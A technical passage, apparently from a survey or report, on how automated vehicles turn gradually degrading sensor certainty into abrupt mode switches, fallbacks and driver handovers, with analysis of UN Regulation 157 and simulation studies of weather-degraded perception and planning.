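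The acceptable limit for one input also depends on the values of the others. In the stopping example, on the clear day, with detection at 80 metres and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car needs to brake at about 2.9 m/s² or more to avoid the obstacle. In the rain, with detection at 60 metres and a delay of 0.8 seconds, it needs about 4.55 m/s², just above the 4.5 m/s² that its brakes deliver in the table. A fixed requirement of 4 m/s² would therefore be stricter than necessary on the clear day but too low in the rain.

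## Why a gradual loss of certainty ends in an abrupt change of mode

A limit on braking or detection protects the car only if it triggers a response when the car can no longer meet it. Rain thickens over minutes and a lens gets dirty over hours, but at any moment the car is either braking for a pedestrian or driving on, and either the system or a person is steering. Software between the sensors and the brakes therefore has to turn gradual changes into discrete choices.

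### Where degrees become decisions

Perception software makes some of these choices when it sorts objects into classes. Suppose a detector scores an object as 48% pedestrian, 46% cyclist and 6% something else, and passes on only the top class. In a slightly darker image the two leading scores swap, so the prediction stage receives "cyclist" and may predict a speed of 5 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. A change of two percentage points in the scores would then move the object's predicted position three seconds ahead by more than ten metres.

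The software must also decide whether an object exists. A single detection may be a reflection, so a tracker, which links detections from one image to the next, usually waits for several before it confirms an object and passes it on. If the tracker requires three detections in five images and misses are independent, it confirms a pedestrian within a given five images 99% of the time when the detector finds her in 90% of images. At a detection rate of 70% the figure falls to 84%, and at 30% it falls to 16%. In clear weather the rule removes false objects and very few real ones, but in heavy rain it removes more real ones because the detector misses them more often.

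The planner also makes a yes-or-no decision about whether a manoeuvre fits into the available space. Suppose a gap beside a pedestrian is 3.2 metres wide and the car is 1.9 metres wide, which leaves 1.3 metres. The planner requires a clearance of half a metre plus two standard deviations of the pedestrian's estimated position. If the standard deviation is 0.35 metres, the required clearance is 1.2 metres and the car drives past. If it rises to 0.45 metres, the required clearance is 1.4 metres and the car has to stop.

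An end-to-end network may have no explicit classes or confirmation rule, but it must still choose one path, because averaging a path to the left of a pedestrian with one to the right would send the vehicle straight into the pedestrian.

### A machine with modes

Engineers describe a system of this kind as a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete switches. It has a list of modes, a controller for each mode, and a set of conditions for switching between them:

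ẋ = f(x, k_q(x̂)), with a switch from mode q to mode r when x̂ enters G_qr

Here x is the true state of the car and its surroundings, such as its speed and the distance to an obstacle, and ẋ is how fast that state is changing. The system's estimate of the state is x̂, k_q is the controller for the current mode q, and G_qr is the set of estimates that trigger the switch to mode r. The function f describes how the car responds to the controller's commands.

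Both the controller and the switching condition use the estimate. A small error in the estimate usually changes the steering or braking command only slightly. Near the edge of G_qr, the same error can change which controller issues the command, and the car may brake at 6 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can also make the car swing wider and wider, even if each controller alone would return it to the lane centre, so designers often set a minimum time in each mode.

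A designer can fix the switching conditions in advance or let the software compare the modes as it drives. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, take the latter approach. For each mode d, such as automated, manual or emergency, their method calculates an expected utility:

ψ(d) = E[u(d, z, Y, θ, g)]

The utility u scores each mode on criteria such as safety, comfort and travel time, given the planned trajectory z, the future surroundings Y, the driver's future state θ and the current operating conditions g. E averages this score over the forecasts of Y and θ, which might cover the next five seconds. The mode with the highest average score is preferable.

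The preferred mode can change abruptly even when the scores change smoothly. If the score for automated driving slips from 0.80 to 0.74 while the score for manual driving stays at 0.75, the preferred mode switches from automated to manual. The system rates the two modes about equally at that point, so a tiny forecasting error can determine which one it chooses. Comparing scores has an advantage over using a fixed limit because it takes the driver's condition into account. If the driver is asleep, the score for manual driving drops sharply and an emergency stop may become the best option.

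### A monitor with a five-metre limit

The simplest switching condition is a single limit. Suppose a monitor triggers emergency braking when the estimated safety margin falls below 5 metres, and checks the margin ten times a second, once per frame (one set of sensor readings). Suppose also that the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3.5 metres, about what three independent errors produce together if each has a standard deviation of 2 metres.

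At a true margin of 15 metres, the estimate has to be wrong by 10 metres, or 2.86 standard deviations, before the monitor trips. That happens in about 0.2% of frames. It sounds rare, but over 100 independent frames, or ten seconds of driving, the probability of at least one false trip is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 19% before rounding the 0.2%. Requiring three low readings in a row almost eliminates these trips:

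| True margin | Low reading in one frame | At least one in 100 frames | Three in a row within 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.2% | 19% | about 1 in a million |
| 8 m | 20% | almost certain | 45% |
| 5 m | 50% | almost certain | almost certain |

Requiring three low readings in a row instead of one delays the response by at least two frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. (Uber's test car in the fatal 2018 crash in Arizona had a longer built-in delay before braking, meant to prevent false alarms.) The delay is this short only when the margin is so small that nearly every frame gives a low reading. If the true margin stays at exactly 5 metres, as it could while the car follows another, three low readings in a row take 14 frames on average, compared with two frames for a single one.

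The monitor can also trip, making the car brake hard, when the true margin is unchanged and only the estimate of it has worsened. If rain doubles the standard deviation of the estimate to 7 metres while the true margin stays at 15 metres, the share of low readings rises from 0.2% to about 8%. A monitor that reacts to a single low reading then has a better than even chance of tripping within one second.

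All these figures hold only if the errors in successive frames are independent, and errors from glare or a dirty lens are not. Suppose each error lasts for ten frames, so that 100 frames contain only ten independent readings. The probability of a false trip in ten seconds at a margin of 15 metres then falls from 19% to about 2%. With the three-frame rule it is also about 2%, instead of one in a million, because a low reading now lasts for ten frames. The rule therefore prevents almost no false trips, but still delays each trip by 0.2 seconds.

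Correlated errors do more harm when the danger is real. At a true margin of zero, the monitor misses the problem in about 8% of frames. If the errors are independent, it usually catches the problem in the next frame. But if errors last for ten frames, there is about an 8% chance that the monitor will miss the problem for a full second, during which the vehicle travels 20 metres.

A single limit also makes the system switch back and forth. Suppose the monitor triggers slower driving instead of an emergency stop, and returns to normal as soon as the estimate rises above 5 metres. With a true margin of 5 metres and independent errors, the mode would change about five times a second. Designers therefore set a higher limit for leaving the slower mode than for entering it, a technique called hysteresis. With an exit limit of 12 metres, only about 2% of frames would end the slower mode, so it would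 last more than four seconds on average.

Separate limits are not enough if the response changes the margin. The car in the earlier stopping example has a delay of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If fog cuts its detection range to 48 metres, its margin at 20 m/s is 4.7 metres and the monitor trips. The car slows to 15 m/s, at which it needs only about 26 metres to stop. Its margin is now almost 22 metres, well above the exit limit, so it speeds up and the monitor trips again, though the fog has not changed. The exit condition should therefore use the margin the car would have at the speed it would return to.

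### The transition rules of UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prescribes modes and switching conditions for Level 3 vehicles with automated lane keeping systems. These systems may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The amended text took effect in January 2023.

| Mode | What starts it | What the system does | What ends it |
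|---|---|---|---|
| Normal automated driving | The driver switches it on and all conditions hold | Keeps its lane, speed and distance | The driver takes over, or another mode starts |
| Transition phase | A failure, an event the system cannot handle, or an unavailable driver | Keeps driving and asks the driver to take over | The driver takes over, or a minimum risk manoeuvre starts |
| Emergency manoeuvre | A collision that braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent | Brakes, fully if necessary, and may swerve | The risk has passed; the system keeps operating |
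| Minimum risk manoeuvre | No response from the driver, or a severe failure | Slows to a standstill | The car has stopped, or the driver takes over |

For a known event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop beforehand if nobody responds. For an unexpected event or a failure, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request must escalate within 4 seconds and include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. A minimum risk manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, unless a severe failure requires it to start at once. During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Once the system has stopped the car, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start, which is a very strict form of hysteresis.

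At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². If the driver doesn't respond, the car could travel more than half a kilometre between the request and the standstill. The regulation requires sensors with a detection range of at least 150 metres at that speed, so an obstacle that comes within range just after the request could be only about four seconds away. The driver can safely be given 10 seconds only because the system must keep driving and avoiding collisions in the meantime. If a sensor problem prompted the request, the same sensors may have to detect that obstacle.

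The regulation reduces this risk by also requiring a gradual response. The system must lower its maximum speed to suit its current detection range and braking ability. The 150 metres correspond to braking at 5 m/s² after a delay of about half a second. If rain cuts detection to 100 metres and braking to 3 m/s², the same calculation gives a maximum speed just over 80 km/h. A car that has already slowed to that speed has more time when a mode change comes, provided the system has detected the reduction in its range.

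GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises later supplements, which deal with data recording, electromagnetic interference, engine restarts and lane changes rather than the timing of transitions. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, which will exist alongside the new global rules for automated driving. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft rules on 30 July 2026, and the rules become binding unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to enter into force in January 2027. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

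### What each fallback depends on

A fallback is itself a piece of driving, and the stages that carry it out may be the ones whose degradation made it necessary.

| Fallback | What must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Brakes and a correct estimate of detection range | Does nothing about an object the car never detects |
| Stopping in the lane | Brakes and a rough idea of the lane | Leaves a stationary car in traffic |
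| Pulling over | Localisation, steering, prediction, and sensing to the side and rear | Needs most of the pipeline |
| Asking a remote operator | Cameras, a data link, a free operator and the car's own driving | Fails when many cars ask at once |
| Handing over to a driver | An attentive driver, and a system that can drive until then | The driver may respond late or not at all |

Stopping in the lane requires the least from the car, so it is still possible when most other systems have failed. The danger depends on the road. A stationary car is a nuisance on a quiet street, but drivers approaching from behind on a motorway at night may not expect it. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can also change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

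To change lanes, the system has to know what is coming from behind. If it detects nothing in the next lane, Regulation 157 tells it to assume a vehicle just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. For a car doing 80 km/h beside a lane with a limit of 130, the regulation's formula requires the sensors to reach about 113 metres back. If the car first slows to 60 km/h, the figure rises to about 156 metres, because the imagined vehicle closes in faster. Slowing down compensates for poor sensing ahead but demands better sensing behind, and heavy spray may leave the car with neither. (The assumed speeds are lower for a hard shoulder.)

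To pull over, a vehicle must also correctly identify what has just happened. After a collision in San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the new global rules set out when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition but not how, which leaves designers free to choose among these manoeuvres.

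Remote help is a limited substitute for the pipeline. Under the European rules quoted by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, a remote intervention operator may not drive the vehicle, and the automated system must keep performing the driving task throughout. An operator can confirm that a road is closed, for instance, but cannot compensate for a car that can no longer determine its position. The vehicles in a fleet also share the data link and the operators, so a failure of either can affect the whole fleet at once, as a mass stoppage of robotaxis in San Francisco showed.

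### Handing over to a person

A driver can see the road and does not share the sensors' faults, but someone who has been reading for twenty minutes needs time to understand the situation. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested whether a gentler transition than a complete handover would help. Their simulated car kept driving and asked the driver to watch the road.

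Thirty-two BMW employees rode at 120 km/h on a simulated motorway while doing a task on a screen. The request came six seconds before the car would reach a possible hazard, such as a person standing beside a broken-down vehicle. In two of the six situations, a person or a piece of machinery moved into the lane two seconds after the request, leaving the driver four seconds. Another 16 employees drove the same route manually.

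Drivers in the automated car who intervened did so an average of 2.11 seconds after the hazard started to move, compared with 1.70 seconds for the manual drivers. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds. After 2.11 seconds, the hazard was about 63 metres away, but a hard stop at 7 m/s² from that speed takes 79 metres. Braking alone would not have been enough for the average driver, and everyone who intervened steered.

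Those averages leave out the drivers who never intervened. Drivers who only watched the road did not take over in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 2 of 20 (10%) for those who also had their hands on the wheel. Every manual driver reacted. Some people in the automated car had expected it to deal with the hazard itself. The difference between 30% and 10% could be chance (p = 0.087), and Gold and colleagues grouped the drivers by what they did rather than what they had been told to do, so the more alert ones may have chosen to hold the wheel. The participants were also young, averaging under 28, and knew they were in a simulator. These limitations do not as easily explain why a sizeable minority looked at the road after a warning and still did not intervene.

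The time a driver takes to grip the wheel is an incomplete measure of a handover. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes a spike in workload when a driver resumes control. Eriksson compared handovers in a simulator with handovers on real roads, and tracked how steadily drivers steered and kept their lane position afterwards.

A driver who responds quickly can still be wrong about which mode the car is in. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* models this mode confusion with two sets of probabilities. a_ij is the probability that the car goes from mode i to mode j at the next step, and b_ik is the probability that the driver believes the car is in mode k when it is in mode i. In a "miss", the driver thinks the automation is on when it is off. If a car is in manual mode for 10% of a journey, and the driver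 wrongly believes it is driving itself for 2% of that time, nobody is in control for about 7 seconds in every hour. In a "false alarm", the driver acts although the automation is still on.

The paper's production-car example is the Tesla Model S, whose driver assistance required constant supervision. One pull of a lever switched on adaptive cruise control, and two quick pulls added automatic steering. If the car registered only one of the two pulls, the driver might sit back and watch while nobody steered. Turning the wheel switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so a driver who thought they had full manual control could find the car still holding its speed.

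Research on real roads also suggests that confusion arises at transitions. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, found mode confusion in an on-road study of a car with several levels of automation. In an online survey, Kim found no dominant understanding of which tasks the car would still perform after a driver intervenes, so designers cannot simply match the interface to what most people expect.

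Estimates of how often drivers are confused remain uncertain because researchers can't observe beliefs directly. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods of measuring confusion for the Dutch government in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*. Questionnaire answers depend on how people interpret the questions, and a slow reaction may come from tiredness instead of confusion. The review also distinguishes between misreading what the car is doing, not knowing what it can do, and underestimating the danger. For example, a driver may feel the car slow on a hill and conclude that the cruise control has detected the traffic ahead. A clearer display of the current mode would not correct that mistake.

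Regulation 157 limits the number of possible modes. When the driver switches off the automated system, the car may not automatically switch to a function that continuously steers or controls speed. This excludes a fallback like the one Gold and colleagues tested, in which the car keeps driving under supervision. For the new rules, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed in December 2025 to permit fallback from automated to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Another proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the system reduce its control gradually and take it back if the person is not driving safely. That would make the handover less abrupt, but the driver would have to share control with the system for a few seconds while it withdraws.

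### Early warnings and the people who ignore them

If people need time, it makes sense to warn them before the limit. Ríos Insua and colleagues propose a method that forecasts the probability that the car will leave its ODD within the next few seconds. The driver gets a standard warning when this probability passes a lower threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. Drivers then learn of the gradual loss of certainty in steps, whereas a single limit hides it until the last moment. People seem to like such steps. Gold and colleagues' participants found the request to watch the road comfortable and useful, although not very safe, and preferred not to get a full takeover request every time. In Kim's simulator experiments, information about what the automation was doing increased drivers' trust and acceptance.

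One objection to early warnings is that most are false, and people learn to ignore them. A simple calculation supports at least the first part. Suppose the benefit of a timely, necessary warning is 50 times as large as the annoyance of a needless one. Warning is then worthwhile whenever the probability of trouble exceeds about 2%, and at that threshold 49 out of 50 warnings are needless. If the needless warnings make the driver slower to react to the necessary one, that warning is less useful than the calculation assumed, and the threshold should be higher.

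The five-metre monitor has the same problem. At a steady true margin of 15 metres, single low readings would trigger it about 77 times an hour if the errors were independent, or in about 8 separate episodes an hour if each error lasted ten frames. Even at the lower rate, if the margin really fell below the limit once in ten hours, the driver would experience nearly 80 false episodes for each real one.

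Gold and colleagues' experiment may contain a mild version of this effect. Four of its six requests required no action, and the first two that each driver received were always harmless. Some drivers may have learned that a request to watch the road was nothing to worry about. No group received only serious requests, so the experiment cannot separate such learning from general trust in the automation.

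Grading the warnings helps only if the lower-level ones disturb the driver little. Kim notes that warning sounds attract attention effectively but irritate drivers, which is a reason to reserve them for critical warnings and show the rest on a display. But a driver who is reading won't see the display, and the US road-safety regulator has questioned whether Tesla's driver assistance warns people in time when its cameras lose visibility. Slowing down early avoids this problem because it doesn't require the driver's attention, although a false alarm still causes disruption, much of it to the traffic behind.

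## Simulation experiments: from degraded sensing to worse plans

Slowing down early helps only if the system can detect that its sensing has got worse. Researchers measure the decline in perception by running the software on recordings made in bad conditions, or on clear recordings that they degrade on purpose. They mostly use simulators to study how this decline affects driving, where a bad plan can lead to a crash without hurting anyone.

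### What weather, dirt and misalignment do to the sensors

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Weaker returns, false points from droplets | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops blur the image, wet roads reflect lights | Fewer points, some of them false | Little effect |
| Low sun | Part of the image saturates | Slightly more noise | No effect |
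| Dirt | Hides or blurs the same part of every image | Blocks pulses in some directions | Thick mud or wet snow weakens the signal |
| Misalignment | Shifts every object by the same angle | Shifts every object by the same angle | Shifts every object by the same angle |

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists three effects of fog, rain and snow on lidar. Attenuation weakens the pulses, so distant objects may return too little light to be detected. Backscatter from droplets or snowflakes adds points where there is no object. The points on real objects also become sparser, so the software has less information about their shape. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies that found that fog and rain affect radar negligibly but lidar and cameras moderately to severely.

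The type of weather is a poor guide to how much a camera can record. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a set of drives recorded with all three kinds of sensor, by the state of the camera image. The image is completely clear in 21 sequences, while snow, rain or fog hides every object in 9. The remaining 28 contain partly blocked images.

Misalignment is hard to detect because each sensor's data still look normal. If a camera has turned slightly relative to the lidar, the software will match the laser points on a pedestrian with pixels to one side of her, which may show only the road. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) mentions that misalignment can degrade sensor fusion, but it tests only blocked cameras and thinned-out lidar data.

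### How much accuracy and calibration detectors lose

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera-based detectors on about 12,000 clear daytime images. They then tested them, without further training, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their measure of accuracy, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector both for finding objects and for avoiding false detections. It gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people. Three of the five detectors show the range of results:

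| | YOLO11m | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear days | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Loss in fog | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Loss in rain | 24% | 19% | 35% |
| Loss in snow | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| Loss at night | 54% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error on clear days | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Calibration error at night | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Darkness reduced accuracy the most, and fog hardly reduced it. The averages depend heavily on rare classes, though. YOLO11m lost 91% of its accuracy on trucks at night, but the night images contain only 22 trucks. It lost 22% on the 2,000 cars and 35% on people. The clear images come from a different collection, so the losses also include the effects of different cameras and streets. Only a test on clear-weather images from the same collection as the night and fog images could separate these effects from those of the weather.

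To measure calibration, Mahin and colleagues grouped the detections by confidence. For each group, they calculated the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct detections, then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of detections in its group. YOLO11m's calibration error was slightly lower at night than on clear days, even though its accuracy had more than halved. A detector can therefore become less accurate without becoming overconfident.

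The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the calibration error leaves out people the detector missed, who have no confidence score. On clear days, YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the images, and 75% of its "person" detections were right. At night, 74% were still right, but it found only 36% of the people. A planner that received these well-calibrated confidences at night would still receive no information about almost two-thirds of the people.

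The calibration of Faster R-CNN and DETR got worse in every kind of bad weather. DETR was inaccurate even on clear days, and Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors with the same learning rate, so DETR's poor results may reflect its training more than its design.

The number of misses also depends on the confidence threshold above which the software keeps a detection. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a threshold on clear days so that a detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28–36% at the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A tracker could remove some of these.

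Taylor and colleagues propose that designers instead choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a detection if its probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), or 10% for λ = 9. This works only if the probabilities stay accurate in bad weather. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather removes this requirement, but the car must then identify the weather, and the researchers could not distinguish fog from other conditions using the camera alone.

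Combining sensors limits the loss, as long as they do not degrade together. Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion, a network that merges camera and lidar data into an overhead view. They blurred parts of the camera images in the pattern of real dirt on a lens and removed lidar points at random.

| Sensors used | Clean data | Camera blocked | Lidar heavily thinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6% | 20.9% | – |
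| Lidar only | 64.7% | – | 34.1% |
| Both | 68.5% | 65.7% | 50.1% |

With both camera and lidar, a dirty camera lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Even with heavily thinned lidar data, the combination did better than a clean camera alone. But the experiments degraded only one kind of sensor at a time, whereas heavy rain degrades both. Removing lidar points at random is also milder in one respect than real fog, which removes distant points first and adds false ones nearby.

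Lidar accuracy fell sharply only when Kumar and colleagues removed a large share of the points, so an average over mild and severe conditions can hide the level at which this drop occurs. The KITTI-C benchmark includes 27 kinds of artificial corruption, such as rain, fog and strong sunlight, each at five levels of severity. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses the average over all five levels as its main measure. The five separate figures would be more useful for setting the limits of an ODD.

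Training on bad weather is an obvious remedy, but *AW-MoE* (2026) reports that when one network learned from a mixture of weather conditions, the adjustments for different conditions conflicted and its performance became unstable. The paper instead proposes a network with specialised parts for different weather.

### Two predictors and one planner

Worse perception endangers people only if it changes how the car drives. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the perception stage passes its uncertainty about an object's class to the prediction stage. They compared two networks that predict the paths of other road users. Trajectron++ takes in only an object's position and motion. HAICU, which is based on Trajectron++, also takes in the probability of each class (for example, 48% pedestrian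 and 46% cyclist). Both output several possible paths, each with a probability, and give a mean position and a covariance matrix for every moment along each path.

Both networks fed the same planner, which follows a route as smoothly as it can while keeping clear of the predicted positions. For each one, it calculates an ellipse:

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β

Here y is a possible position of the other vehicle's centre, μ is the predicted mean and Σ is the predicted covariance matrix. The designer chooses β so that the ellipse contains the other vehicle's centre with a given probability. For 95%, β is about 6, and if the uncertainty is equal in all directions, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of about 2.4 standard deviations. The planner enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps the car's centre outside it. The planner therefore treats more of the road as blocked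 when the stated uncertainty is larger.

The tests took place in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, with other vehicles that react to the car. They were closed-loop, so each of the car's decisions affected the situations that followed. As a baseline, the researchers added a predictor that projects everyone forward at their current speed and direction, with a small fixed uncertainty. They tested all three predictors with predictions 3 and 8 seconds ahead.

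| Predictor | Horizon | Progress | Time to collision (s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 3 s | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| HAICU | 3 s | 0.73 | 1.44 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Constant velocity | 3 s | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Trajectron++ | 8 s | 0.43 | 1.19 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 8 s | 0.68 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 8 s | 0.77 | 1.69 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

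Progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver, and jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. At 8 seconds, HAICU's lead of 0.24 over Trajectron++ is more than three times its standard error if the runs are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead of 0.07 over constant velocity is only about 1.2 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in overall score at 3 seconds.

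Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's advantage to better-calibrated predictions that result from passing on class uncertainty, but their own figures make this doubtful. The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU ran in the driving tests without the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. It was trained on a different dataset that does contain them, which may have helped. Its predictions on the nuPlan data were also no better calibrated than those of Trajectron++. Both networks had a calibration error of 0.13 at 8 seconds, and at 3 seconds HAICU's was slightly worse (0.19 against 0.17).

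The researchers give more weight to another measure, the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a predictor for assigning a low probability to what happened. At 8 seconds, HAICU scored 1.95 and Trajectron++ scored 3.29, where lower is better. This measure combines accuracy and calibration, and it does not rank the three pipelines by how well they drove. The constant-velocity pipeline scored 1,720, by far the worst, but drove much better than the Trajectron++ pipeline.

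A simpler explanation for the planner's slow progress with Trajectron++ might be that the predictions were too wide. Shah and colleagues report the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their spread. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in both directions, the entropy is 1 + ln(2πσ²). At 8 seconds, the reported values correspond to a σ of about 2.4 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.95 metres for HAICU. With a 95% ellipse, the planner would keep away from Trajectron++'s predicted positions by nearly 6 metres plus the size of the vehicles, which is more than the width of a lane.

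The covariance-scaling experiment provides a partial test of this explanation. The researchers multiplied all the predicted covariances by a factor before passing them to the planner, and measured the overall score again:

| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

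A factor of 1/4 halves the standard deviation and makes Trajectron++'s predictions about as wide as HAICU's, but Trajectron++'s score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. Width therefore explains little of the gap, and the predicted paths themselves must have differed in some important way. In one example from Shah and colleagues, HAICU predicted that a vehicle behind the car might turn right, and Trajectron++ did not. Training both networks several times would show whether such differences come from the class probabilities in the training data or from variation between training runs.

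Both pipelines drove worse as the stated uncertainty grew. Trajectron++'s overall score fell about as steadily as HAICU's, although Shah and colleagues describe its response to scaling as erratic, which is true of its progress and jerk. HAICU scored best at a factor of 1/3, which they take as a sign that its predictions were too cautious. Part of that gain came from driving less safely. As the factor fell from 1 to 1/4, progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but the time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The exact optimum is also uncertain, because the unscaled HAICU pipeline scored 0.73 in this experiment and 0.79 in the main one, a larger difference than most of those between neighbouring scaling factors.

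The experiment gives stronger evidence that accuracy on recorded drives is a poor basis for choosing a predictor. At 8 seconds, the closest of five paths sampled from Trajectron++ was on average 4.7 metres from the true path, compared with 5.7 metres for HAICU, yet Trajectron++ led to much worse driving. HAICU was more accurate than Trajectron++ on the dataset that contains class probabilities, so the probabilities may well help, but nobody tested those predictions in simulated driving.

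### An agent informed of its blind spots

In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) gave a driving agent exact information about the errors in its perception. The agent was a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It drove 150 metres along a straight road in the CARLA simulator, behind two vehicles that braked periodically, and controlled only its speed. It received a larger reward for finishing sooner and was penalised for colliding or taking too long.

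The agent's perception was a coarse overhead image, from which the researchers temporarily deleted some of the nearby vehicles. They trained one agent on correct images, another on faulty images, and another on faulty images with a signal that identified the missing vehicles. The agent trained on correct images always hit the vehicle ahead when that vehicle was missing from the image. The other two behaved as follows in 60 trials with a changing mixture of errors:

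| | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the vehicle ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average length of a trial | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |
| Trials completed | 58% | 33% |

The uninformed agent had learned to be cautious all the time, since any image might be wrong. The informed agent adapted its distance to the error. In one trial, it closed to within 10–15 metres when only the vehicle behind was missing, and gradually dropped back when a vehicle in front was. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the information helps the agent drive faster while taking account of risk.

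The completion rates do not support the second half of that conclusion. The informed agent finished fewer trials than the uninformed one with every type of error, and also when the images were correct (60% against 70%). In the mixed trials, it averaged 2,516 steps out of a permitted 7,500, so at most about a third of the trials can have run out of time. Collisions probably account for many of the other failures. The agent seems to have used the information mainly to drop apparently unnecessary precautions, which its reward for speed encouraged. Such information is not always harmful, since Arnez and colleagues' drone passed more gates when it had information about its uncertainty. The effect depends on what the planner or agent gains by taking risks.

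Grabowsky and colleagues' agent also had perfect information, whereas a real system has to estimate how reliable its perception is. *Uncertainty propagation from sensor data to deep learning models in autonomous driving* (Wang, Wang and Yue, 2025) compares two ways of doing this under various kinds of sensor noise. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Deep ensembles measure how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ. More noise increased the uncertainty and worsened the networks' performance, which impaired driving decisions.

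Estimates from Monte Carlo dropout correlated more closely with safety and took less computing time. But the two methods differed significantly in which samples they marked as highly uncertain. If a monitor uses such an estimate to trigger a fallback, the choice of method will affect which scenes make the car slow down or stop.

### Whether end-to-end networks remove the problem

Engineers train all parts of an end-to-end network together, so its planner can learn to tolerate perception errors that are common in the training data, but it may not tolerate unfamiliar ones. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a network that planned a path off the road because it had wrongly given the area beyond the road's edge a high probability of being drivable.

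Their solution was to make the network's doubt explicit. Part of their camera-only network divides an overhead map into small cells and estimates the probability p that each cell is drivable, taking into account the uncertainty of its own output. Each cell then receives the score

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

where H is 0 if the network is certain and 1 if p is 0.5. A cell with a p of 0.99 scores 0.95, but one with a p of 0.9 scores only 0.71, because doubt pulls the score towards a neutral 0.5. A candidate path gets the score of its worst cell, and the planner discards any path that crosses a non-drivable cell. One very doubtful patch therefore counts against a whole path, however clear the rest of it is.

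Ryu and colleagues tested versions of the network on difficult and safety-critical scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Basic camera network | 59.70 |
| With an overhead map | 66.55 |
| With a map and its uncertainty | 69.19 |
| With a map, its uncertainty and training to follow lanes | 69.74 |
| Human driver | 89.74 |

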